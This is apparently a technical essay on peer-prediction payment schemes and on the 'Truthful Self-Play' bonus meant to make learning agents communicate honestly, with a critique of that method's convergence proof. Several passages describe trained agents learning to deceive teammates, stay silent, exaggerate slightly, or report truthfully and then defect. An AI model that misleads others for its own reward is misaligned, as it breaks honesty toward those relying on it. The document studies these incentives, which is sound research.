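In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a different solution, which works with only two agents but needs several similar tasks. For yes-or-no reports, the payment on a shared task is

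An agent gains 1 point if it and its peer give the same report on a shared task, and loses 1 point if its report on a second task matches the peer's report on a third.

Agents that always report 1 match on the shared task, but their reports on the other two tasks also match, so the payments cancel. Honest agents' reports match more often on the same task than on different tasks. For the rescuers, each new victim is a new task, and honest reports about different victims match half the time. The table compares the two methods. In every row, both agents receive the same average payment.

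| Behaviour | Agreement on the same task | Logarithmic score | Agreement across tasks | Multi-task payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one reverses its signal | 0.32 | −0.90 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| One honest, one always reports 1 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both reverse their signals | 0.68 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always report 1 | 1.00 | −0.39 | 1.00 | 0 |

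Shnayder and colleagues give a short proof that no other behaviour pays more than honesty here. For each pair of signals i and j, define

Δᵢⱼ = P(agent sees i and peer sees j) − P(agent sees i) × P(peer sees j).

This measures how much more often the pair occurs on one task than it would by chance. The average payment is the sum of Δᵢⱼ over all pairs of signals for which the two reports agree. For the rescuers, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for each pair of matching signals and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 for each pair of different signals. Honest reports agree exactly when the signals match, so the sum includes both positive entries and neither negative one, and the average payment is 0.18. If an agent ignores its signal, the average payment is zero, because every row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

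This scheme is *strongly truthful*, which means that honesty by both agents pays strictly more than any other joint strategy, except one in which both relabel their signals in the same way. Shnayder and colleagues also define a weaker property. A scheme is *informed truthful* if honesty by both agents pays at least as much as any other joint strategy, and strictly more than any in which at least one agent ignores its signal.

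The weaker property is useful when there are more than two possible signals. Suppose two graders mark essays from one to five. When one grader thinks an essay deserves a one, the other is more likely than usual to choose a one or a two. Under the simple payment, the graders can earn more by agreeing to report a one whenever they think an essay deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism removes this advantage by also counting two different grades as agreement if honest graders give that pair to the same essay more often than by chance. The designer has to know which pairs are positively correlated, but not how strongly.

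The condition that makes the simple payment strongly truthful often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Correlated Agreement is informed truthful, but not always strongly truthful. For example, if two grades are positively correlated with exactly the same set of grades, a grader can report one in place of the other without lowering their expected reward. Uninformative equilibria also remain. If an agent's peer always gives the same report, every strategy earns the agent zero on average, so it has no reason to become honest. Informed truthfulness guarantees that agents who all ignore their signals earn less than they would if they all reported honestly.

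The proof assumes that the tasks are statistically alike and that agents cannot tell which tasks count for which part of the payment. It also covers only strategies based on the signals in the model. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the objection that agents might earn more by coordinating on something else they can all observe. Suppose half the essays are long, and both graders pass the long ones and fail the short ones. They always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different ones, so each earns 0.5 without reading the essays, which is more than the rescuers earn from honesty. One proposed remedy is checking a random sample of reports against the truth, where that is possible.

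### Whether learners become honest

Suppose one rescuer's peer is honest with probability p and otherwise reports 1. When this rescuer sees a 0, it expects its peer to report 0 with probability 0.68p. Under the logarithmic score, it should report 0 only if 0.68p is above 0.5, which requires p to be above about 0.74. As in the stag hunt, learners reach the good equilibrium only if their partners are already fairly reliable. Under the multi-task payment, honesty earns 0.18p on average and constant reports earn nothing, so honesty is better whenever p is above 0.

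Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, found the same pattern in simulated populations where strategies spread when they earn more than average. When the payment rewarded simple agreement, populations in which at least half the agents began honest could still end up with every agent giving the same report. The original peer-prediction method also tended to move populations towards constant reports. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment and two positively correlated signals, populations became honest from any starting mix of honest and constant reporters. The simulations did not include agents that report the opposite of their signals.

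Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved a convergence theorem for individual learners. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each receive a yes-or-no signal in every round. Each chooses among four options: report the signal, report its opposite, always report 1 or always report 0. Alice earns 1 if her report matches Bob's from the same round, and loses 1 if it matches his from the previous round. Bob's payment works the same way.

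Each agent keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, given the other's actual reports, and chooses its next option at random with probabilities that depend only on these totals. The theorem requires that

- the rule treats all options alike, apart from their totals;
- an option with a higher total is at least as likely to be chosen as one with a lower total;
- the probability of choosing the leading option approaches 1 as its lead grows; and
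- the probability of choosing anything else falls quickly enough that its sum over ever larger leads is finite.

Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that makes each option's probability proportional to an exponential function of its total, satisfies all four conditions if its learning rate is fixed. Feng and colleagues added the last condition in a revision, after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the convergence claim in the 2022 version. Without that condition, they can still show that the probability of choosing the eventual favourite approaches 1, but not that the agents ever stop choosing other options.

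Under these conditions, if the signals are positively correlated and drawn from the same distribution in every round, then with probability 1 the two agents eventually either both report their signals or both reverse them. The proof uses a cancellation like the one in potential-based shaping. Always reporting 1 gains a point when Bob reports 1 and loses it in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, and the higher of the two is never lower than the total for either constant option. Alice therefore chooses whichever of honesty and reversal has the higher total at least a quarter of the time.

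If Alice favours honesty and Bob favours reversal, the totals for both options fall until at least one agent switches. Once both favour the same option, its total tends to grow, by 0.18 per round in the rescuers' case. They then choose it more often, which makes its total grow more reliably.

Feng and colleagues count it as truthful convergence when both agents reverse their signals, because the reports still contain all the information and need only relabelling. They note that a designer who knows which signal is more common could tell the two outcomes apart. This would not help in the rescuers' case, where both signals are equally common. By symmetry, the agents there are as likely to end up reversing their signals as reporting them truthfully, which matters a great deal unless whoever uses the reports can learn what they mean.

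The theorem covers only settings with two possible signals and agents whose learning rules stay fixed over time. Agents must also know what each option would have earned, which ordinary reinforcement learners don't. They learn from the payment alone, with no task reward that might favour lying.

Feng and colleagues also show that having *no regret*, a common standard of good learning, does not guarantee truthful reports. A learner has no regret if its average reward eventually matches what the best single option would have earned against the same opponent behaviour. For any payment scheme based on a fixed number of past rounds, they construct two no-regret learners that never use their signals. In a simple case, two agents always report 1 and each earns about zero. Neither has regret, because every other option would also have earned about zero against such a partner.

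Their simulations do not test the theorem. The program drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumption about correlation, and the measure of convergence also counted agents that settled on the same constant report.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled experiment on whether people reach the equilibria of a peer-prediction scheme. Nearly 2,000 online workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round, a group visited one of two types of house, chosen with equal probability. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared with the others'. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30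 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but could not talk.

Under the first payment rule, three honest players could expect $0.91 each, while three players who all reported M&M's received $1.50 each. The share of groups in the all-M&M's equilibrium rose from 8% to about 46% during the game, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. Under a second rule, which paid $1.50 for agreeing on either sweet, about 36% of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the more common sweet, and fewer than 4% settled on reporting honestly.

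Gao and colleagues also tested rules for four players designed to discourage identical claims. One rule, based on another idea from Jurca and Faltings, paid a player the most for agreeing with exactly two of the other three. If all four made the same claim, each earned $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 if all were honest. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on identical claims, but none settled on honesty. Players earned $0.57 on average, more than if everyone had been honest. Another rule, under which identical claims were not an equilibrium, also produced no honest groups.

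In a final version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying. Their result is less informative about tasks such as grading an essay, where a flat payment gives people no reason to make an effort. They also point out that playing repeatedly with the same group creates equilibria that a single round doesn't have. Kong and colleagues add that the players saw the payments but nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have good reason to. The experiment did not test the multi-task payment.

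Other studies with people are more favourable to peer prediction. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes mention a study by Faltings and others in which peer-prediction payments encouraged effort and workers did not appear to coordinate on uninformative reports. They suggest that the task's many possible answers made coordination harder. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an opinion-polling platform. Peer prediction performed about as well as the markets and could also handle questions they could not.

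## Truthful self-play: a peer-prediction bonus that sums to zero

Reviewers and survey workers only report what they have seen. Learning agents often also act on one another's reports, so an agent can get more task reward by sending a false one. *Unbiased Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) proposed a peer-prediction bonus for this situation. A later version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 as *Truthful Self-Play*, which is also the method's name. Self-play means training agents with or against copies of themselves. Here, the agents share one neural network, but each has its own observations, memory and reward.

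One of Ohsawa's test games shows why such agents might mislead each other. Predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, and the predators that have arrived split a reward of 1 per step. When a second predator arrives, the first one's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, while the group gains only the 0.05 that the newcomer no longer loses. A predator that has found the prey therefore benefits from keeping the others away, by staying silent or sending them to the wrong place.

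Agents had learned to stay silent in earlier experiments. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, a network that Ohsawa later trained with the new bonus. Each IC3Net agent can share its internal state with the others or close a gate and share nothing. In a predator-prey game, the predators communicated almost constantly when every arrival at the prey raised their rewards. When an arrival lowered the others' rewards, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey. When the prey could also send messages, it learned not to.

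### One step of training

An agent's internal state is a list of 64 numbers that summarises what it has seen and heard so far. A message is also a list of 64 numbers, so an agent can send its entire internal state. Ohsawa calls a message truthful if it equals the sender's internal state. At each step of the game:

1. Agent i receives a partial observation and updates its internal state to hᵢ.
2. It sends a message zᵢ, which may differ from hᵢ.
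3. It reads the others' messages, updates its internal state again and takes an action aᵢ. The game gives it a task reward rᵢ.
4. The training program scores agent i's message against the action of every other agent.
5. The program turns the scores into bonuses that sum to zero.
6. It adjusts the shared network, making actions, messages and ways of reading messages more likely if they led to a high reward, with the bonus multiplied by β.

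The scores in step 4 form a table called the score matrix, with a row for each sender and a column for each actor. Its entries are

ℓᵢⱼ = ln π(aⱼ | zᵢ) if i and j are different agents, and 0 if they are the same.

Here π is the part of the network that turns an internal state into action probabilities. The program feeds it agent i's message as if it were an internal state, and looks up the probability of the action agent j took. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, with agent j's action in place of the peer's report.

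The shared network turns reports into forecasts in place of the centre, so nobody has to specify how the agents' signals are related. Ohsawa relies on the fact that agents with the same network and the same internal state choose each action with the same probability. This works well if all the agents should do the same thing, but it is less convincing for two predators on opposite sides of the prey, which should move in opposite directions. If one predator truthfully reports its own position, the network may predict the wrong move for the other.

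Ohsawa calls the bonus an "imaginary reward" and writes an agent's full reward as the complex number rᵢ + √−1·bᵢ, where rᵢ is the task reward and bᵢ is the bonus. This notation doesn't affect learning, because the update in step 6 uses the real part plus β times the imaginary part, which is the ordinary shaped reward rᵢ + βbᵢ. Keeping the parts separate makes it easy to measure welfare, which is the sum of the real parts.

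### Subtracting the average

Logarithmic scores are never positive, so paying them directly would lower the group's total reward. The program therefore adds up each agent's row of the score matrix to get Sᵢ and subtracts the average over all n agents:

bᵢ = Sᵢ − (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n.

For example, suppose three agents can go left or right, and all three go left. The network gives "left" a probability of 0.8 when it reads agent 1's or agent 2's message, but only 0.2 when it reads agent 3's.

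| Sender | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Agent 3's action | Total | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| Agent 2 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| Agent 3 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 | −3.22 | −1.85 |

The average total is −1.37. Agent 3 in effect transfers 0.92 to each of the others, and the bonuses sum to zero apart from rounding. Ohsawa tried bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and used 10. With that weight, agent 3 would lose 18.5 in this step, while a predator earns at most 1 per step from the task. The calculation takes little compute, since 20 agents need only 380 scores per step.

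The bonus is a transfer between agents, so the shaped rewards still add up to welfare. Ohsawa aims to change what each agent gains from lying without changing the group's best outcome.

Economists had used the same subtraction for forecasts of outside events, such as elections. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) describes a 2004 rule by Kilgour and Gerchak that pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score. With n forecasters, the subtraction leaves (n−1)/n of a forecaster's own score, because that score is part of the average. Their forecast doesn't affect anyone else's score, so the honest forecast is still the best one.

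In truthful self-play, the events to predict are the agents' own actions. Agent 1 can therefore influence the average that the program subtracts from its score, because that average depends partly on how well agents 2 and 3 predicted agent 1's action. Miller and colleagues avoid this kind of influence by subtracting only a score that the agent's report cannot affect.

In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) also subtract a baseline that the agent cannot influence. Language models bet on their own forecasts of events whose outcomes later become known. The scheme adapts a rule that subtracts an average weighted by the bets. That rule is guaranteed to keep agents honest only if they don't change their beliefs after seeing one another's reports, but agents that communicate constantly do change them. Luo and colleagues instead calculate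 the baseline from only the other models' forecasts and bets, so each model does best by forecasting what it believes, whatever the others do. The payments may no longer sum to zero, but the designer can limit the scheme's losses.

A zero total prevents the whole group from earning more by coordinating its reports, but a smaller group still can. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If both report 0.5 instead, their combined score under the quadratic rule rises by 0.36 whether or not the event happens. Chun and Shachter prove that such gains survive the subtraction for any group of two or more forecasters that doesn't include everyone. With a third forecaster in the contest, the subtraction would reduce the pair's gain to 0.12, and the third forecaster would lose 0.12. Their proof concerns forecasts of outside events, but agents that exchange messages throughout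 a game have more opportunity to coordinate than forecasters who report once.

### A game with one bit of information

Ohsawa illustrates the method with a small game for two agents. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent independently sees it with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing. The agents exchange messages at the same time, and then each says whether the state is 0 or 1. The task rewards depend on who is right, with c between 0 and 1.

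| | Agent 2 right | Agent 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 right** | c, c | 1, −1 |
| **Agent 1 wrong** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Welfare is 2c if both agents are right and 0 otherwise. Without a bonus, an agent that has seen the state does best to give the right answer, because it earns c instead of −1 if the other agent is right, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is wrong. But it then earns more if the other agent is wrong, 1 instead of c.

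Suppose agent 1 has seen the state, and agent 2 believes agent 1's message unless it has seen the state too. With probability λ, agent 2 has seen the state, so the message makes no difference and both agents earn c. With probability 1 − λ, agent 2 relies on the message. Agent 1 then earns c by telling the truth and 1 by lying, so lying increases its expected task reward by (1 − λ)(1 − c).

For this game, Ohsawa replaces the logarithmic score with a simpler loss, which is 1 if a message differs from the other agent's answer and 0 if it matches. Each agent's bonus is the other agent's loss minus its own, so an agent whose message doesn't match loses β and the other gains β. The rewards below assume that agent 2 is honest and that an agent that has seen nothing says so and receives no score for it.

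| Agent 1's message | Agent 2 has seen the state | Agent 2 has seen nothing |
|---|---|---|
| True | c, c | c, c |
| False | c − β, c + β | 1, −1 |

Agent 1 earns c if it tells the truth. If it lies, it expects λ(c − β) + (1 − λ). Honesty pays more when

c > λ(c − β) + (1 − λ),

which rearranges to λβ > (1 − λ)(1 − c), or

β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ.

With c = 0.5, the minimum weight changes greatly with λ.

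| λ | Expected task reward from honesty | Expected task reward from lying | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 49.5 |

The weight rises so steeply because a lie lowers the sender's score only when the receiver has seen the state for itself. If the receiver has seen nothing, it believes the lie and gives the answer that the lie predicted, so the false message earns the same perfect score as a true one. Ordinary peer prediction prevents this by hiding an agent's report from its peer until the peer has reported. Truthful self-play cannot hide messages this way, because the agents communicate to influence each other's actions. As λ falls, a lie is more likely to succeed and less likely to be penalized, so β must be larger to compensate for both.

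The exact bound also depends on how the program subtracts the average. In this game, the bonus is the full difference between the two agents' losses. The general algorithm subtracts the average of both losses, which gives half that difference, so the required weights double, from 0.5 to 1 at λ = 0.5 and from 4.5 to 9 at λ = 0.1.

The pair's welfare is much higher when both agents are honest. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, welfare is 1 when both are right. Both agents see the state a quarter of the time, exactly one sees it half the time, and neither sees it a quarter of the time. Honest agents are both right in the first two cases. In the last case they guess separately, and both are right in a quarter of those guesses. Average welfare is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.8125. If agents always lie and the receivers keep believing them, the middle term disappears and average welfare is 0.3125.

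That comparison exaggerates the damage from lying, because an agent that had learned to expect lies would stop believing them. It could reverse a message that was always false, so the likely outcome without a bonus is an uninformative equilibrium. An agent that has seen nothing then guesses right half the time, and welfare is 0.5625. The bound on β is unaffected, because a receiver has good reason to believe an honest partner.

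Ohsawa treats 0.8125 as the global optimum, but the agents could do slightly better. If they agreed beforehand to answer 1 whenever neither had seen the state, they would both be right in half of those cases instead of a quarter, and welfare would rise to 0.875. The gain would come from coordinating their guesses, as the two rescuers do when they agree on a door, and honest messages alone do not achieve this.

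The calculation also assumes that an informed agent must send either the truth or its opposite and cannot stay silent, pretending to have seen nothing. If it could, and such messages went unscored, an uninformed partner would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. With c = 0.5, the agent would then average 0.75 by staying silent and 0.5 by being honest, and no bonus weight could deter it from silence. The logarithmic score in the full algorithm should discourage this, because a message without information gives each answer a probability of one half and scores −0.69, whereas a clear and correct message scores close to 0.

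Finally, the derivation varies only the messages. It assumes that agents answer as well as their information allows, even though the bonus also depends on their answers.

### The general theorem

The one-bit game has a single kind of lie, so it is easy to calculate what the lie gains and what it costs. Ohsawa's main theorem extends the comparison to any game in which agents see part of the state, exchange messages and receive individual rewards. Let V be an agent's expected total task reward, B its expected total bonus before weighting, and φ the network parameters that determine its messages. The theorem states that truthful self-play converges to the global optimum if β is finite and

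sup |∂V/∂B| < β,

where "sup" stands for the highest value that the ratio reaches for any φ.

The ratio measures how much task reward an agent can gain for each unit of bonus it loses by changing its messages. In the one-bit game, an agent that switches from honesty to lying gains (1 − c)(1 − λ) in task reward and loses λ in bonus. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the bound derived above.

Ohsawa's argument relies on the scoring rule being proper, which means that sending anything other than the true internal state lowers the sender's expected bonus. When β exceeds the exchange rate, this loss outweighs any task reward the sender gains by lying, so truthful messages become the best response. Once all agents are truthful, each can act on what the others know, and Ohsawa concludes that self-play then finds the best joint policy. Because the bonuses sum to zero, they don't change which joint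 policy has the highest total reward. The argument holds for a family of proper scoring rules, not only the logarithmic score, and some of them also suit continuous actions such as steering.

To argue that learning converges, Ohsawa compares the bonus to a baseline, which many learning algorithms subtract from the reward to make learning less noisy. A suitable baseline does not change the average direction of the updates. Ohsawa argues that a bonus averaging zero has the same property, and then applies a standard theorem about gradient-based learning.

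This guarantee is stronger than that of most incentive schemes. The theorem about formal contracts, for example, guarantees that every equilibrium is efficient, but not that learners will find one. Ohsawa's theorem covers both the incentives and the learning, and the designer only has to choose a large enough β.

In some games no finite β is large enough to meet the condition. For example, if only agent 1 can ever see the state in the one-bit game, agent 2 always acts on the message. A lie then raises agent 1's task reward from c to 1 without ever reducing its bonus, so the exchange rate is infinite. In larger games the rate is hard to calculate, because it depends on every way of changing the messages and on how the other agents would respond. The designer has to choose β by trial and error, as Ohsawa did, and cannot be sure that it meets the condition.

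## Whether the bonus leaves the global optimum unchanged

A designer could not rely on Ohsawa's theorem even with a large enough β, because its proof has gaps that remain for every β. The part about the group's total reward is sound, however. The bonuses sum to zero at every step, so the shaped rewards add up to welfare for every β and every joint policy, and the global optimum does not change.

Any transfer between agents leaves the total reward, and therefore the global optimum, unchanged, even if the transfer is harmful. Suppose a program took 100 units of reward from an honest agent whenever its partner lied, and gave them to the liar. The totals would stay the same, but agents would now have an incentive to lie. Unlike potential-based shaping, a transfer that sums to zero can change each agent's best responses, and truthful self-play has to change them to make agents honest. The theorem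 therefore needs separate arguments that the global optimum becomes an equilibrium and that learning reaches it.

### Honest agents can still defect

Ohsawa connects honesty to the global optimum with a proposition that, in symmetric games, self-play reaches the highest welfare once the agents are truthful. Whether this is true depends on what "symmetric" means. Game theorists usually call a game symmetric when the players are interchangeable, so that two agents who swap actions also swap rewards.

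The prisoner's dilemma from the first section is symmetric in this sense and is a counterexample that the paper does not consider. Both agents know every payoff, so no message can change what either should do. Neither gains by lying, so any positive β satisfies the theorem's condition. Yet even when both agents are honest, each still earns more by defecting, so welfare is 2 instead of 6.

Trained agents have behaved this way too. In Piche and colleagues' coin game, language models reported their hands truthfully and then each claimed all the coins.

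"Symmetric" might instead mean that all agents receive identical rewards. This rules out the dilemma and makes the global optimum an equilibrium, because an agent that lowered the group's reward would also lower its own. But worse equilibria can remain. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, even if both are honest. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that one planner choosing for everyone can treat such a game as a single-agent problem, whereas separate learners still have to settle on the same solution.

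This reading also excludes the games that motivated the method. Agents in the one-bit game and predators that split a reward lie because their rewards differ. Agents with identical rewards may fail to develop useful messages, but they have no reason to mislead each other.

### Why the bonus is not a baseline

Ohsawa's argument that learning converges treats the bonus as a baseline. The agents learn by policy gradient, a method that samples an action and makes it more likely in proportion to the reward it brought. If all rewards are large and positive, every sampled action becomes more likely at first, and it takes many samples for the better ones to stand out. Programs therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in that state, so that only actions that did better than usual become more likely.

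Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average update as long as b does not depend on the action. Its average contribution is

Σₐ π(a|s) · b · ∇ ln π(a|s) = b · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition for language models: once the prompt is known, the baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. It may be random, and it may depend on other responses to the same prompt. If b does depend on the action, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains, it cannot move outside the sum, and the result may not be zero.

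The bonus in truthful self-play depends on the agent's own message, because it is meant to reward some messages more than others. The proof establishes only that the bonus averages zero, not that it is independent of the message. A small example, not from the paper, shows the difference. In it, an agent tells the truth with probability φ = 1/2. Under policy gradient, a true message changes φ by +2 times the reward and a false one by −2 times the reward.

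| Term added to the reward | After a true message | After a false message | Average term | Average change in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus for honesty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The baseline has a non-zero average and no effect on what the agent learns. The bonus averages zero and makes the agent more honest.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. A baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not what the agent tries to maximise, so it is "not a reward-shaping term". If the bonus were a baseline, it could not make any agent more honest. But it is meant to do that, so a convergence result for learning without the bonus does not establish anything about learning with it.

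A similar issue arises in training language model agents that use tools. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) describes a method that omits parts of an update depending on the model's answers, and explains that this changes the expected update because the model itself produced those answers. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a supposed baseline that breaks the independence condition can make learning settle on a worse policy. Truthful self-play makes the change intentionally, but it needs its own proof of convergence.

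### How agents gain by contradicting each other

Subtracting a group average can be harmless. Han and Hu show that when a program samples G responses and subtracts their average reward from each, the update is (G−1)/G times what it would be if the program subtracted the average of only the other responses. The subtraction is harmless in this case because the other responses are independent of the one being evaluated. In truthful self-play, however, the other agents' scores depend on what agent 1 does, because their messages have to predict its action.

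With two agents, agent 1's bonus is

b₁ = ½ [ln π(a₂|z₁) − ln π(a₁|z₂)].

The bonus rewards agent 1 when its message z₁ predicts agent 2's action, as intended. But it also rewards agent 1 for taking an action a₁ that agent 2's message made unlikely. With n agents, if the average scores are similar, the part of the bonus that depends on an agent's message is n−1 times as large as the part that depends on its action. The unwanted incentive therefore remains in a larger group but is relatively weaker.

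In the one-bit game, this incentive puts an upper limit on β. Ohsawa's derivation does not include this limit because it varies only the messages. Like that derivation, the calculation below uses the full difference between the two agents' losses as the bonus. Suppose both agents have seen the state and sent true messages, and agent 2 answers correctly.

| Agent 1's answer | Task reward | Bonus after weighting | Total |
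|---|---|---|---|
| Right | c | 0 | c |
| Wrong | −1 | β | β − 1 |

A wrong answer makes agent 2's true message look false, so agent 2 transfers a reward of β to agent 1. Agent 1 answers correctly only if c > β − 1, that is, β < 1 + c. The same limit applies if agent 1 knows the state only from agent 2's message.

Honest messages require β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ, and correct answers require β < 1 + c. Both are possible only if

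(1 − c)(1 − λ) < λ(1 + c), which simplifies to λ > (1 − c)/2.

For c = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| λ | β must exceed | β must be below | Is there a suitable β? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | No |

No weight works when agents see the state a quarter of the time or less. Under the general algorithm, which halves the bonus, both limits double and the condition on λ stays the same. These limits also assume that an informed agent cannot stay silent, because no β deters silence in this version of the game.

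Above the upper limit, each agent does best when its message matches the other's answer and its answer contradicts the other's message. This resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium in that game is for both players to choose at random.

The logarithmic score has a similar effect at any β. If the network predicts an agent's action with 99% confidence and there is one alternative, choosing the alternative raises the agent's bonus by ½ ln 99, or about 2.3. With Ohsawa's chosen weight of β = 10, this adds 23 to the agent's reward. The agents share a network, so when they also have the same internal state, the prediction equals the agent's own probability of taking the action. The average effect on its actions is then exactly β/2 times the slope of the policy's entropy (its unpredictability).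 Programmers often add a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but here the bonus must be large enough to give agents an incentive to be honest.

Its effect is easy to calculate for one-shot games between two honest agents with nothing to hide. If both cooperate with probability x in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs each agent 1 + x in task reward. Learning settles where the entropy term offsets this cost:

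(β/2) ln((1 − x)/x) = 1 + x.

The table gives the solution for β = 10, along with the same calculation for the stag hunt.

| Game | Best equilibrium without the bonus | Welfare | Behaviour with the bonus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | 2 | each cooperates 43% of the time | 4.2 |
| Stag hunt | both hunt stag | 8 | each hunts stag 47% of the time | 5.4 |

The bonus raises welfare in the dilemma only because random behaviour is better than mutual defection. However large β is, the agents never cooperate more than half the time. In the stag hunt, the bonus stops the global optimum from being an equilibrium, even though it doesn't change the welfare of any joint policy. In longer games, an action can have larger effects on task reward, which may outweigh the incentive to be unpredictable.

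### Lies that cost almost nothing

The proof also assumes that a message earns the best expected score only if it equals the sender's internal state. But the score depends on the message only through the action that the network predicts from it. Suppose a predator knows that the prey is two squares to the north but reports it as five. If both messages lead the network to predict a move north, the false one scores as well as the true one. The false message may still mislead a teammate about when to turn, so the sender can gain task reward without losing any bonus.

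Even a lie that does change the prediction costs very little if it is small. A proper score is highest at the truth, so its slope there is zero. Suppose an agent believes that its peer will go left with probability 0.7, and gains 0.01 in task reward for every 0.01 by which its message overstates this probability. Raising the stated probability from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the expected logarithmic score by only 0.00024. At β = 10 the lie costs 0.0024 and gains 0.01. The best statement q solves

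q − 0.7 = q(1 − q)/β,

which gives 0.84 for β = 1, 0.72 for β = 10 and 0.702 for β = 100. A larger weight reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it.

The theorem's condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the exchange rate |∂V/∂B| divides by the slope of the bonus, which is zero at the truth. If a slight exaggeration gains task reward in proportion to its size, the rate is infinite there and no finite β exceeds it. Peer prediction over a fixed list of signals and the one-bit game both avoid this problem, because every false report differs from the truth by at least a fixed amount. The problem remains for messages made of 64 adjustable numbers, which can differ from the truth by arbitrarily small amounts.

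### The lying agents that nobody should believe

Ohsawa also overstates how badly agents do without the bonus. The paper uses the one-bit game to support the claim that self-play misses the global optimum in every game where agents are not truthful. One example cannot establish this. If messages don't affect anyone's choices, agents can lie and still reach the global optimum.

The example also works only if receivers keep trusting messages that are always false, which is not a best response. With c = 0.5, an uninformed receiver earns −1 by believing such a message and 0.5 by believing the opposite, so the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

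| Behaviour when c = λ = 0.5 | Welfare if uninformed agents guess separately | Welfare if they share a default guess |
|---|---|---|
| Senders lie and receivers believe them | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| Receivers ignore messages | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| Senders are honest and receivers believe them | 0.8125 | 0.875 |

The gain from honesty is 0.25 when compared with the more plausible outcome in which receivers ignore messages, half of the 0.5 that the paper's figures imply. It is half for any c and λ, because the paper's gain is 4cλ(1 − λ) and the gain over ignored messages is 2cλ(1 − λ).

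The bonus can still help agents leave this uninformative outcome. If an informed agent must send either 0 or 1 and its partner ignores the message, lying brings no task reward. The partner has seen the state with probability λ and then answers correctly, so a false message loses λβ on average. Honesty is therefore better for any positive β, which gives the partner a reason to start listening. Once the partner listens, the agent is again tempted to lie, and only then must β exceed the lower limit. If silence carries no penalty, however, an informed agent whose partner ignores it does better by staying silent, since even a true message may fail to match an uninformed partner's guess.

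### Whether learning reaches an honest equilibrium

To prove that the agents become honest, Ohsawa claims that the reward, including the bonus, is a strictly concave function of the network's parameters. Such a function has at most one peak, so an agent that keeps moving uphill cannot stop at a worse one. A proper score has a single best forecast, but a neural network can produce the same forecast with different parameters. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the network's behaviour. If one setting is the best, so is the other, which is impossible for a strictly concave function.

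The assumption fails even without neural networks. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a small problem with one agent and a separate set of probabilities for each state, in which the expected reward is not concave in the parameters. The same paper proves that, even without concavity, any point where learning stops is close to optimal in the simplest version, where the parameters are the probabilities themselves, if the agent visits the important states often enough. But that result covers only one agent with one reward, and an agent that uses a neural network can at most learn the best policy the network can represent.

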